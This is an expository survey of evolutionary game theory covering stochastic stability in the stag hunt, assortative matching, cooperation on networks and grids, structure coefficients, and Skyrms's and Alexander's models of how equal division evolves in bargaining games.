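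As the mistake probability ε goes to zero, mistakes become ever rarer but the probability of a lucky matching draw stays the same, so in the limit only the number of mistakes matters. A 1/99 chance that two newcomers meet barely changes their expected payoff. But players who respond to a single round sometimes see newcomers who have met only each other, as if matching were completely assortative.

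| Stag hunt, 100 players | Mistakes to leave all-hare | Mistakes to leave all-stag | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs, random matching | 76 | 25 | all-hare |
| Average payoffs, α = 0.2 | 70 | 31 | all-hare |
| Average payoffs, α = 0.5 | 51 | 50 | nearly even |
| Average payoffs, α = 0.6 | 39 | 62 | all-stag |
| Average payoffs, search among 3 candidates | 38 | 63 | all-stag |
| One round of actual random pairs | 2 | 21 | all-stag |

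Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that convergence is relatively fast. With a mistake rate of 1 in 100 and everyone adopting the better strategy each period, the population leaves all-hare about once in 535 periods and all-stag less than once in 10²¹ periods.

Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that the result needs a large enough population. With fewer than (2R − T − S)/(R − T) players, a single hare hunter spoils a large enough fraction of the hunts to overturn all-stag, and the risk-dominant convention wins. This threshold is 5 in the stag hunt. It would be 32 if two stag hunters earned 3.1 each instead of 4, and it grows without limit as the advantage of stag hunting over hare hunting shrinks toward zero.

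Miękisz also showed that this result can reverse in a large population if players revise their strategies one at a time. For any low but fixed mistake rate, a large enough population then spends nearly all its time close to the risk-dominant convention. A lucky pair of stag hunters now converts only one other player. Three stag hunters can form only one pair among themselves, so they average at most 2.67 and their number falls again. To reach the tipping point, the population needs many lucky draws in a row, which are unlikely in a large population because the number of mixed pairs stays close to its expected value. If everyone revises at once, one lucky draw converts the whole population, and a large population favours the efficient convention instead. Miękisz concludes that predicting long-run behaviour in any particular model requires knowing both the number of players and the mistake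 rate.

Playing more rounds between revisions also makes payoffs depend less on luck in matching. With infinitely many rounds, the version with actual random matching becomes Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, but Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds for any finite number. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, traced the conflict to the order of two limits. The efficient convention is selected if the mistake rate goes to zero first, and the risk-dominant one is selected if the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

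Which order of limits is the better guide depends on how rare mistakes are and how many rounds players play between revisions. Suppose 100 players make mistakes 1% of the time and play ten rounds between revisions. Two stag hunters among hare hunters must then meet each other in at least eight of the ten rounds to do better than the rest, and the chance of this is about 5 in 10¹⁵. All-stag is still selected, because the population is even less likely to leave it. With twenty rounds, the two stag hunters must meet sixteen times, and all-hare is selected. But if players make mistakes only 0.1% of the time, all-stag is selected with twenty rounds as well.

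The order of limits stops mattering if players imitate smoothly, meaning that small differences in payoff change the chance of copying only slightly, and if a single newcomer has some chance of taking over. The Moran process, a standard model of reproduction in finite populations, meets both of Ellison and colleagues' conditions. Robson and Vega-Redondo's model does not meet them, because everyone always copies the better strategy and a lone stag hunter always does worse than the hare hunters.

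### How players learn

In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, players react to what they and others earned. If players instead know the population's mix and choose the best reply to it, chance pairings don't affect their choices, so leaving all-hare takes about 75 mistakes and leaving all-stag about 25, even when they play in actual pairs.

The reversal at α = 1/2 also depends on the learning rule. The mistake counts under assortment are for players who copy whichever strategy earns more. Players might instead choose a best reply, taking the partners they now meet as given. With α = 0.6, hare hunters never meet stag hunters more than 40 per cent of the time, so they would switch only by mistake. Stag hunters are content as long as they make up more than about 38 per cent of the population. Every mix above that level is a state of rest, and single mistakes can move the population up or down through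 these mixes. If the share of stag hunters drifts below 38 per cent, the population moves to all-hare, and leaving all-hare takes about 39 simultaneous mistakes. All-hare is therefore selected in the long run for these players, but not for imitators with the same α.

When players sample only a few others, a population can move from one convention to another without random mistakes. Suppose each player looks at two others and plays the best reply. Someone who sees one stag hunter and one hare hunter expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so only players who see two stag hunters hunt stag. If everyone revises at once, the share of stag hunters goes from x to x² at each step, and falls from 99 per cent to less than 1 per cent in nine steps. Sandholm (2000) proved a general version in *Almost Global Convergence to p-Dominant Equilibrium*. Suppose a strategy is the best reply whenever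 at least one in k opponents uses it, and players sample k others. If some positive fraction of the population uses the strategy at the start, the probability that the population converges to it approaches 1 as the population grows.

Mistake counting also assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. James Bergin and Barton Lipman pointed out in 1996 that either convention can be selected if players err more often in some states than in others. For example, if hare hunters err at rate ε and stag hunters at the much lower rate ε⁴, the 25 mistakes that overturn all-stag are as unlikely as 100 mistakes by hare hunters, and all-stag is selected.

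Mistake rates can differ because some mistakes lose more payoff than others. Under the logit rule, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses. The first player to err in all-hare loses 3, and later ones lose less as stag hunters accumulate. In a population of 100, the losses add up to about 112 on the way from all-hare to the tipping point and about 12 on the way from all-stag. All-hare is still selected in the long run, and the ratio of 9 to 1 matches Harsanyi and Selten's products for the two equilibria. Under the two-pool process, the two totals become equal at α = 1/2, so selection still reverses there.

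Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull also recovered Young's result for players who must spend effort to avoid mistakes, as Newton (2008) summarises in *Coalitional stochastic stability*. *Conventions Under Heterogeneous Choice Rules* (Newton, 2019) traces the classic results to an asymmetry in how players update. In mirror-image situations, a move towards one convention is at least as likely as the corresponding move towards the other. If every rule in use has this asymmetry, any mixture of the rules selects the same convention, even if the players revise at different times.

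Attitudes to risk can change the selection. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let players value a random payoff Z at (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)], which exceeds the average payoff for risk-seeking players (β > 0) and falls short of it for risk-averse ones (β < 0). In the stag hunt the tipping point becomes

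(e³ᵝ − 1)/(e⁴ᵝ − 1),

which is 0.75 as β approaches zero, 0.36 at β = 1 and 0.97 at β = −1. It passes one half at β ≈ 0.61, the point at which a player values an even chance of 4 or nothing as highly as a certain 3. Above that, all-stag wins. Mohammadi and co-authors show that greater risk-seeking favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium under logit choice as well, while greater risk aversion favours the equilibrium with the better worst case.

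When players differ in their attitudes to risk, a population can settle on an outcome that is worse than either convention. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two players earn 4 each if both play the efficient strategy and 2 each if both play safe. If they choose differently, the safe player earns 3 and the other earns 0. Risk-seekers make up 30 per cent of the population and play the efficient strategy if more than 2 per cent of players do. The other 70 per cent are risk-averse and play it only if more than 88 per cent do. The two groups can therefore settle on different strategies, and average earnings are then 1.97, slightly less than if everyone played safe.

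Young's method selects this split in the long run. With 100 players, it takes 3 mistakes to move from the safe convention to the split and 13 to move from the efficient convention to the split, a total of 16. The smallest totals for the safe and efficient conventions are 41 and 61. Making some players more risk-seeking can fix this, but only if the change is large enough and reaches enough people. A larger change cannot make up for reaching too few people, and reaching more people cannot make up for too small a change.

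### How long selection takes

All these results describe where a population eventually spends its time, which may be too far in the future to matter. With average payoffs, random matching and one mistake in a hundred, a population of 100 stag hunters takes about 10²⁷ periods to move to all-hare, the convention selected in the long run. If each period lasts a second, that is two billion times the age of the universe. With 1,000 players, the move requires about 250 simultaneous mistakes and takes far longer.

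*Interactive Alignment* suggests that stochastic stability may be the better model of medium-run evolution, but this therefore depends on the setting. In a population like this one, the starting mix determines what anyone will ever observe. Selection can happen within a realistic time if a few mistakes are enough to shift the convention, as when players sample a handful of earlier choices, react to one round of actual pairs, or interact only with a few neighbours.

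## Fixed neighbours

In a network model, each player has a fixed place and plays only with its neighbours. Assortment develops even though players don't choose or leave their partners. Players copy their neighbours, or a neighbour's offspring replaces a player who dies, so over time players with the same strategy end up next to each other.

### A row of players

In one model with fixed neighbours, players stand in a long row, each with one neighbour on either side. In every round a cooperator loses 1 and adds 3 to the payoff of each neighbour, while a defector does neither. Each player then adopts whichever strategy earned more on average among itself and its two neighbours. This is one case of the model in *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, 1996), which joins the ends of the row to form a circle.

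When four adjacent cooperators are surrounded by defectors, the two inside earn 5 each and the two at the edges earn 2 each. The defectors beside them earn 3 each, and all other defectors earn nothing. A defector next to the group sees a cooperator who earned 2 and two defectors, itself included, who earned 1.5 on average, so it starts to cooperate. A cooperator at the edge sees two cooperators, itself included, who earned 3.5 on average and a defector who earned 3, so it keeps cooperating. The group therefore gains a player at each end in every round. A lone cooperator earns −1 while the defectors on either side earn 3 each, so it starts to defect. Two adjacent cooperators also disappear, but a group of three grows.

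Defectors survive in small groups. Two adjacent defectors between groups of cooperators earn 3 each, more than the cooperators next to them, so they keep defecting. Those cooperators keep cooperating because their other neighbours earn 5. A lone defector earns 6 and both its neighbours copy it, but the three defectors then earn little, the outer two switch back, and the cycle starts again. Eshel and colleagues prove that if cooperation survives at all, at least 60 per cent of players cooperate, which is the share when groups of three cooperators alternate with pairs of defectors. The proof requires the cost of cooperating to be less than half of what each neighbour receives.

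Members of a group of four cooperators meet other cooperators three quarters of the time on average, however large the population is. A network can therefore keep rare cooperators in contact with each other, which partner search could not do. The difficulty is forming the first group. Three adjacent players who cooperate by mistake are enough to lead the population out of all-defect, whereas the number of mistakes needed to remove every group of cooperators grows with the population. Here the population is therefore mostly cooperative in the long run, whether mistakes become rare first or the population becomes large first.

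The result depends on the payoffs. In the running prisoner's dilemma a cooperator pays 1 for each partner, so 2 in all. Cooperators at the edge of a group then earn 1 and those inside earn 4. The average of the two is 2.5, but the defector next door still earns 3, so the edge cooperators switch to defecting and every group shrinks until it is gone.

Cooperation can survive in this game if players compare payoffs over a wider neighbourhood than the one they play in. If they play only with adjacent players but compare payoffs up to two places away on each side, a group of five or more cooperators gains two players at each end in every round. This is because defectors can then see the payoffs of cooperators inside the group, who meet only other cooperators. Skyrms, who credits the point to Eshel, Sansone and Shaked, calls this wider comparison the crucial modification in models of neighbours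 (Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*).

The opposite arrangement, in which players affect many others but copy only a few, favours spite, meaning behaviour that harms both others and oneself. Skyrms gives the example of a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that makes a poison to which it is immune, but reproduces more slowly as a result. In a well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners cannot do enough damage to make up for their slower reproduction, but in a petri dish, where bacteria stay near their relatives, a clump of them can take over. Experimenters have observed both outcomes.

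With larger neighbourhoods, cooperation can also be less secure when its cost is lower. Eshel and colleagues let each cooperator give 1 to each of its four nearest neighbours. If the total cost of cooperating is between 5/6 and 1, cooperators survive only in groups of five or more, and they are always present in the long run. If the cost is between 3/4 and 5/6, groups of three can survive, and the pockets of defectors can sit closer together. A series of single, well-placed mistakes can then wipe out cooperation, while restoring it takes four mistakes at once. As mistakes become rarer, only defection remains. But in a very large population with a fixed mistake rate, such a series hardly ever happens, and the conclusion reverses.

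### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and co-authors published a simple rule for networks in which everyone has k neighbours. If a cooperator pays c to give b to each neighbour, natural selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

"Favours" means that n cooperators among N players take over with a probability greater than n/N, which is their chance when payoffs have no effect, as *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* explains. Xiao and Wu (2019), in *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation*, give two conditions for the rule. Selection must be weak, so that payoffs change a player's chance of reproducing only slightly. Reproduction must also follow the death-birth process, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with chances proportional to their fitness.

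A short calculation shows where k comes from. Under weak selection, players fill empty places almost regardless of payoffs, and this blind copying is enough to create assortment. Let α be the index of assortativity between neighbours. The new player in an empty place copies any given neighbour with probability 1/k. Otherwise it copies one of the others. On a large network with few short loops, two neighbours of the same player resemble each other only through that player, so the index between them is α². Once the pattern has settled,

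α = 1/k + (1 − 1/k)α².

One solution is α = 1, where everyone is already alike. The other is α = 1/(k − 1), which is 1/2 with three neighbours and 1/7 with eight.

Suppose a player dies, and a neighbouring cooperator and defector compete for the empty place. Both had the dead player as a neighbour, so only their other k − 1 neighbours can differ. Among these, the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperating neighbour than the defector. This extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while cooperating with k neighbours subtracts kc. The cooperator therefore has the advantage if b > kc.

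The running prisoner's dilemma example has b/c = 3, so selection favours cooperation only if everyone has two neighbours, as in a row. If b/c were 5, selection would favour cooperation with up to four neighbours.

The outcome depends on which players compete. In the birth-death process, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, so a cooperator and a defector competing at a boundary are neighbours. The defector receives b from this cooperator, which cancels the benefit the cooperator gets from having one more cooperating neighbour elsewhere and leaves only the cost. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* reports that defection therefore always prevails. It also reports that under imitation, in which players weigh their own payoffs along with those of their neighbours, the threshold is b/c >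 k + 2. This is higher than k because some of the players being compared are neighbours.

### The structure coefficient

Corina Tarnita and co-authors extended this kind of result to all games with two strategies in 2009. Under weak selection, the strategy that earns R against itself is the more common one in the long run if

σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network and on how players revise their strategies, but not on the payoffs. In a large population with random matching, σ is 1 and the condition becomes the usual test for risk dominance.

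*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* relates the critical benefit-to-cost ratio to σ by (b/c)* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), so knowing the ratio is enough to find σ. A critical ratio of k gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Dividing the two-pool condition, (1 + α)R + (1 − α)S > (1 − α)T + (1 + α)P, by 1 − α gives σR + S > T + σP with σ = (1 + α)/(1 − α), which equals (k + 1)/(k − 1) when α = 1/k.

A network with k neighbours and death-birth updating favours the same strategies as the two-pool process with α = 1/k. The index between neighbours is slightly higher, at 1/(k − 1), but the two players competing for a place share one neighbour, which reduces the effect of the index. The equivalence covers only which strategy is more common under weak selection, not the growth of particular groups or the time a change takes.

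The table applies the condition to the running stag hunt, but with a varying payoff for hunting stag together. The last column shows how much each of two stag hunters must earn for selection to favour hunting stag.

| Neighbours (k) | Index between neighbours | Equivalent α in the two-pool process | σ | Stag payoff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 4.80 |
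| 8 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.29 | 5.33 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 5.71 |
| Random matching | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

The running stag hunt pays 4, so three neighbours are already too many.

Clustering can matter even without a game. Xiao and Wu placed two mutants with a fixed fitness among six players on a circle, again with death-birth updating. By their formulas, mutants with twice the fitness of the others take over in 71 per cent of cases if they start side by side and in 64 per cent if they start apart. Mutants with half the fitness take over in 6 per cent of cases side by side and in 8 or 9 per cent apart. Clustering therefore magnifies an advantage or disadvantage the mutants already have. When an isolated mutant dies, its place is lost whatever its fitness, because both its neighbours are of the other type, but when one of a pair dies, the other can compete for the place.

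In most real networks, players have different numbers of neighbours. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* shows that the death-birth threshold is then the average number of neighbours, so it is 4 if half the players live in communities with two neighbours each and half in communities with six. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allows links to differ in strength as long as each player's links add up to the same total. An "effective degree", roughly the number of neighbours that count, then captures the network's influence.

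*Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* covers large networks where some players have many more neighbours than others. If all players update equally often, the threshold is again about the average number of neighbours. It is lower if well-connected players update less often than poorly connected ones, and higher if they update more often.

### Conventions among neighbours

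A network does not always favour the efficient convention in a coordination game such as the stag hunt. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that when players on a circle choose best replies to their neighbours and occasionally err, they spend most of their time hunting hare, as they would in a large population with random meetings. Skyrms reports that players on the circle get there much faster.

In the running stag hunt, a player with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare does best to hunt hare. Two adjacent hare hunters in a circle of stag hunters therefore keep hunting hare, and the players on either side join them. If there are 100 players and each errs one time in a hundred, two neighbours err together about once in 100 periods, and hare hunting then takes 49 more periods to cover the circle. When everyone met everyone, the same shift took about 10²⁷ periods. Going back to stag hunting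 is much harder, because any two adjacent hare hunters who remain are enough to undo the change.

Skyrms describes an exception in which one central player, the Huntsman, plays with everyone else and revises strategy much less often than they do. If the Huntsman switches by chance, the others probably follow within two rounds, whichever convention the group had before. In the long run, the group hunts stag about half the time.

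Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, shows that neighbours who revise their strategies in random order coordinate on the risk-dominant one by choosing best replies, even if they never make mistakes.

*Stochastic stability in spatial games* (Miękisz, 2018) offers an explanation for why noise does not help. Under the logit rule, where costly mistakes are less likely, each arrangement of players on a grid has a score. In the running stag hunt, each pair of neighbouring stag hunters adds 1, each pair of neighbouring hare hunters adds 3, and mixed pairs add nothing. The population spends the most time in the arrangement with the highest score, which is all-hare. With three strategies there may be no such score. In one of Miękisz's games on a circle, the long-run winner under a constant mistake rate is the strategy that does best against any half-and-half mix of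 itself and another strategy. Under the logit rule, that strategy wins only if there are enough players, and with one choice of payoffs the switch comes at twelve players.

All these results assume best replies. To see how much this matters, suppose two stag hunters who meet earn 5 each and the other payoffs stay the same, so that hunting hare is still risk-dominant. In a long row with stag hunters on the left and hare hunters on the right, the stag hunter at the boundary averages 2.5 per meeting, the stag hunters behind it average 5, and the hare hunters average 3.

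If players choose best replies, the boundary moves to the left, because hunting stag beside one neighbour of each kind earns 2.5, while hunting hare earns 3. If players copy the action with the higher average payoff among themselves and their two neighbours, the boundary does not move. The stag hunter at the boundary sees stag hunters averaging 3.75 and a hare hunter with 3, while the hare hunter at the boundary sees a stag hunter with 2.5 and hare hunters with 3. If players compare payoffs up to two places away, the hare hunter at the boundary also sees a stag hunter who earned 5, which raises the stag hunters' average to 3.75, and switches. The boundary then moves to the right by one player per round.

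Players who use best replies respond to what they would earn at the boundary themselves, while players who imitate respond to what others earn behind it. Eshel and colleagues found that the two conventions can coexist indefinitely if players copy only adjacent neighbours. Under this rule, the efficient strategy can spread against a risk-dominant one only if the risk-dominant strategy earns more against the efficient strategy than against itself, as it would, for example, if hare hunters got in each other's way.

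Ille finds a similar pattern on a grid where players copy the most successful player they can see. If they see and play with the same small set of neighbours, the population is likely to end up at the efficient convention. The risk-dominant convention becomes more likely as they play with more neighbours.

### Grids and uneven networks

Simulations cover stronger selection and more complicated networks than the formulas do. In *Evolution of Cooperation on Spatially Embedded Networks*, Buesser and Tomassini (2012) simulated games among 10,000 players who had eight neighbours on average. Half the players cooperated at the start. Mutual cooperation paid 1, mutual defection paid 0, and the other two payoffs varied in steps of 0.1 to cover prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and hawk-dove games. They averaged 50 runs for each set of payoffs.

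Regular grids produced more cooperation than a well-mixed population in stag hunts, but less in hawk-dove games. They did not produce high levels of cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. Unlike grids, the two-pool process reduced the number of hawks in hawk-dove games.

The difference probably arises from whom players copy. In a stag hunt, a stag hunter surrounded by stag hunters earns as much as anyone can, so copying successful neighbours enlarges groups of stag hunters. In hawk-dove, the highest earner is a hawk surrounded by doves, and copying that hawk breaks up groups of doves.

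Uneven networks, in which a few players have very many links, raised cooperation in hawk-dove games. In these simulations, each player's payoffs from all its partners are added together, so a cooperator with many cooperating neighbours can earn more than a defector with few links. Apollonian networks grow by repeatedly placing a new player inside a triangle of linked players and linking it to all three. This creates local clusters and very uneven numbers of links. Apollonian networks produced high levels of cooperation across the games, and more than other uneven networks laid out in space.

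The revision rule matters on grids as well. In simulations by Roca and co-authors, which *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* summarises, copying the most successful neighbour favoured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma more than any other rule they tried. Citing laboratory experiments, Buesser and Tomassini caution that it is far from clear whether people revise their choices by any of the standard rules.

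## Norms for dividing a resource

In the games so far, cooperators have gained from meeting other cooperators. Bargaining is more complicated, because someone who asks for a lot does best against someone who asks for little. Suppose two people find a cake, and neither has a better claim to it. Each names a share without knowing what the other will ask for. If the demands add up to the whole cake or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

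According to *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999), people who play this symmetric game in the laboratory always split equally. Game theory alone does not predict this, because every pair of demands that exactly uses up the cake is a Nash equilibrium. For example, someone who expects the other player to demand 90 per cent does best to demand 10. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms asked whether evolution could explain the equal split.

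### Bargaining with strangers

The simplest version has three types of player. Modest players demand 1/3 of the cake, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. In the table, m and g are the shares of modest and greedy players in the population.

| | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy | Average, random matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | (1 − g)/2 |
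| Greedy | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2m/3 |

A population of fair players is stable, since a modest newcomer earns 1/3 instead of 1/2 and a greedy one earns nothing. But a population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable. Both types earn 1/3 there, and a fair newcomer earns only 1/4 because half of its partners are greedy. This outcome is unequal and wasteful. A quarter of the pairs are two greedy players, who get nothing, and another quarter are two modest players, who leave a third of the cake unclaimed.

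Equal division has the larger basin of attraction. Alexander and Skyrms measured the basins in a finer version of the game, in which players divide ten dimes and may demand any number of them. They started the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random mixes:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Mix of 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
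| Mix of 1 and 9 | 38 |

In other versions, with coarser or finer demands, 57 to 63 per cent of starting mixes led to equal division. The next most common outcome was always the mix closest to equal division.

Rare mistakes also favour equal division, which Young showed is stochastically stable. Alexander and Skyrms found this explanation unsatisfying because too many players would have to make the same mistake at once. In a population of 10,000 with a stable mix of players demanding 4 and 6, about 1,334 of those demanding 6 would have to switch to 5 at the same time to tip the population towards equal division.

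### Adding a little assortment

Skyrms then let players meet their own kind more often than chance, using the formula of the two-pool process. Modest players still earn 1/3 from everybody. In a population of modest and greedy players, greedy ones now earn (2/3)(1 − α)m, so the two types do equally well when (1 − α)m = 1/2. A rare fair player meets another fair player with probability α and a modest one with probability (1 − α)m, which is 1/2. It therefore earns

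½(α + ½) = 1/4 + α/2.

Suppose two players each demand 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of a resource, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. A player meets its own type with probability α and otherwise meets a random member of the population. When modest players, who demand 1/3, and greedy players, who demand 2/3, coexist in equilibrium, both types earn 1/3 on average. A rare fair player, who demands 1/2, earns 1/4 + α/2 in this population, which is more than 1/3 if α is above 1/6. Below that value the greedy-modest mix is stable, and above it fair players can enter.

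At α = 0.2, the value Skyrms used, the mix would contain 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy players, who would each earn 0.33, while a fair newcomer would earn 0.35. Every population that contains some fair players then ends at equal division. The fair players' advantage is small, though, so a few of them would need about 42 units of time to double their share of the population.

By the same calculation, fair players can enter any mix of modest players who demand k and greedy players who demand 1 − k when α exceeds k(1 − 2k)/(1 − k). This threshold is 0.13 for demands of 4 and 6, 0.17 for demands of 3 and 7, and never above 0.172, so α = 0.2 lets fair players into every such mix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some assortment also makes equal division more likely when all eleven demands are present at the start.

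Skyrms called the result "perhaps, a beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice.

### Who gains from meeting their own kind?

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why anybody should expect like to meet like. Skyrms had suggested that this happens because offspring tend to stay near their parents. That only works if people inherit their bargaining habits or learn them from the people they later bargain with. But Skyrms also wanted the model to cover people who think about what to demand, and for them copying the neighbours can be a mistake, because someone surrounded by modest players does best by being greedy.

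D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that many real situations resemble the game, which needs a referee to take the cake away. The most plausible cases are those where the prize spoils, or an opportunity passes, while people argue over it. Such arguments are usually between acquaintances, who know enough about each other to choose whom to deal with, so it matters whom each type would choose.

Fair players want to meet each other to avoid greedy players. Modest players get 1/3 from everyone, so it doesn't matter to them whom they meet. Greedy players prefer to avoid each other because they get nothing when they meet.

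Suppose first that only fair players sort, again at 0.2. Without assortment among the greedy, the greedy-modest mix goes back to half and half. A rare fair player meets its own kind with probability α and otherwise has an even chance of a modest partner, so it earns

½[α + (1 − α)/2] = 1/4 + α/4,

which exceeds 1/3 only if α is above 1/3. At 0.2 it earns 0.30 and cannot enter. Half of the benefit that fair players had in Skyrms's version came from greedy players having to meet each other, which lowered their numbers in the mix. (D'Arms and colleagues drew pairs one at a time in their simulations, and a fair player could also be the one somebody else drew. By my calculation from their rules, this dilutes the assortment and raises the threshold to 0.4.)

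D'Arms and colleagues modelled greedy players that avoid each other as strongly as fair players seek each other out, by cutting a greedy player's chance of meeting another from g to (1 − α)g. Greedy players then do as well as modest ones when g = 1/[2(1 − α)], which at α = 0.2 gives a mix of 5/8 greedy and 3/8 modest players. When a rare fair player does not meet its own kind, it now usually meets a greedy one, so its average payoff is 1/4, the same as under random mixing.

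| Who sorts, at strength 0.2 | Greedy share of the mix | Earnings of a rare fair player | Strength at which fair players can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.25 | – |
| Everyone meets their own kind | 37.5% | 0.35 | 1/6 |
| Only fair players do | 50% | 0.30 | 1/3 |
| Fair players do, greedy players avoid theirs | 62.5% | 0.25 | 1/2 |

In their simulations, the greedy-modest basin was about 67 per cent larger when greedy players avoided each other than when only fair players sorted. It grew by roughly another 13 per cent when searching for suitable partners reduced a player's payoff. The reduction was largest for players whose preferred partners were scarce. A lone fair player lost 0.06, while a fair player in an all-fair population lost nothing. Modest players also lost nothing, because they never searched.

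### What Skyrms defended and conceded

Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, separated two questions that had been conflated in the dispute. The first is whether equal division is stable, and it is, under both random and assortative matching and under any rule by which the highest-earning strategy gains users. With random matching, for example, a population with more than 70 per cent fair players always ends up all fair, because fair players earn at least 0.35, modest players earn 0.33 and greedy players earn at most 0.20.

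Whether equal division is the only possible outcome depends on who meets whom. Skyrms proved that the result at α = 0.2 holds under any sufficiently small change to the equations. But if fair players keep assorting at 0.2, greedy players must assort with each other at a strength above 1/7 for fair players to enter the greedy-modest mix. Skyrms agreed that arbitrary changes in who meets whom can bring the greedy-modest outcome back, and that the explanation still needs an independent argument for that much assortment at the time the norm evolved.

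Skyrms also suspected that the mix would become unstable again if sorting were easier for everybody. D'Arms and colleagues had reported the opposite, that the mix's basin kept growing when they strengthened both kinds of sorting together. The arithmetic behind the table supports Skyrms at high strengths. At a strength of 1/4, greedy players reach two thirds of the mix and every modest player has a greedy partner. Stronger avoidance cannot help the greedy after that, but stronger assortment still helps fair players, who can invade the mix at strengths above 1/2. This threshold assumes that fair players who don't meet their own kind meet the others at random. It is higher if they meet greedy players more often than that.

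Harms and Skyrms (2007) wrote in *Evolution of Moral Norms* that when players learn whom to interact with, stag hunting can flourish, but in bargaining games "all sorts of things can happen".

### Bargaining with neighbours

Another reply was to let assortment develop instead of assuming it. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice*, Alexander (2000) offered a model of players with fixed positions as an answer to D'Arms and colleagues. In *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, Alexander also proved a sufficient condition for such a population to reach equal division.

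Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours, added up its earnings and then copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 rounds on average, compared with 46 for the replicator dynamics. The other runs all started with fewer than 17 fair players.

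To find out whether the neighbours or the copying rule made the difference, they reran the model with eight new random partners for each player in every round. They also tried a softer copying rule, in which players copy any strategy more successful than their own with a probability that depends on its success.

| Outcome of 10,000 runs | Fixed neighbours, copy the best | Fixed neighbours, softer copying | Random partners, copy the best | Random partners, softer copying |
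|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 9,972 | 9,973 | 6,833 | 6,964 |
| Mix of 4 and 6 | 26 | 26 | 2,560 | 2,418 |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 550 | 556 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 57 |

The copying rule hardly mattered, and fixed neighbours raised the success of equal division from under 70 per cent to nearly 100.

Fair players, who demand 5, earn more than greedy players at the edges of their patches. Suppose a straight edge separates fair players from a mix of modest players, who demand 4, and greedy players, who demand 6. The best-placed greedy player at the edge has three fair neighbours and five modest ones, and earns 5 × 6 = 30. The fair player opposite earns 35, and the fair players behind the edge earn 40. The greedy player therefore switches to demanding 5, and the patch grows.

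Greedier players can spread for a while. Someone who demands 9 and has five neighbours who demand 1 earns 45, and all the neighbours copy that demand. But the players who demand 9 then mostly meet each other and earn little, and two rounds later the fair players, who demand 5, occupy more of the grid than before. In one experiment, Alexander and Skyrms left out the demand for 5, let the population settle into a mix of 4 and 6, and then allowed rare random changes. As soon as a small cluster of fair players appeared, it spread through the whole grid.

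Copying between neighbours answers part of the objection. Greedy players have no reason to seek each other out, but on a grid they end up together because a successful greedy player's neighbours copy it.

Clustering does not reliably spread equal division if players choose a best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them. Someone just outside a fair patch, with three fair neighbours and five from the mix, earns 32 by demanding four. Demanding five earns more only if at least four of those five are modest, and in the mix only about two thirds are. The patch would therefore advance in some places and retreat in others. Players who can move away or refuse a partner could also undo the clustering. Equal division is thus a robust prediction for people who stay put and imitate, but a weaker one for the acquaintances D'Arms and colleagues had in mind, who choose both their partners and their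 demands.

The debate has since moved towards what the models explain. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, again finds that equal division is the likely outcome, for demands of 3, 5 and 7 on ring networks with about half of the links rewired at random. But as Volkov recounts, D'Arms objected in 2000 that a population can split cakes equally without anybody feeling guilty about taking more. In Skyrms's models, the prospect of losing the cake is enough to deter greedy demands, so the models explain fair behaviour but not a sense of fairness. Volkov's answer is to include emotions in the models, described by what they do. Volkov also accepts that a single model probably cannot explain fairness, since what counts as fair differs between cultures. Harms and Skyrms see the evolution of fair behaviour as a first stage, with enforcement and moral language still to explain.

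### When the bargaining is between classes

In the models so far, each player makes the same demand of everyone, but people often treat members of different groups differently. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reviews models with social categories, in which fairness is no longer the expected outcome and discriminatory norms often emerge.

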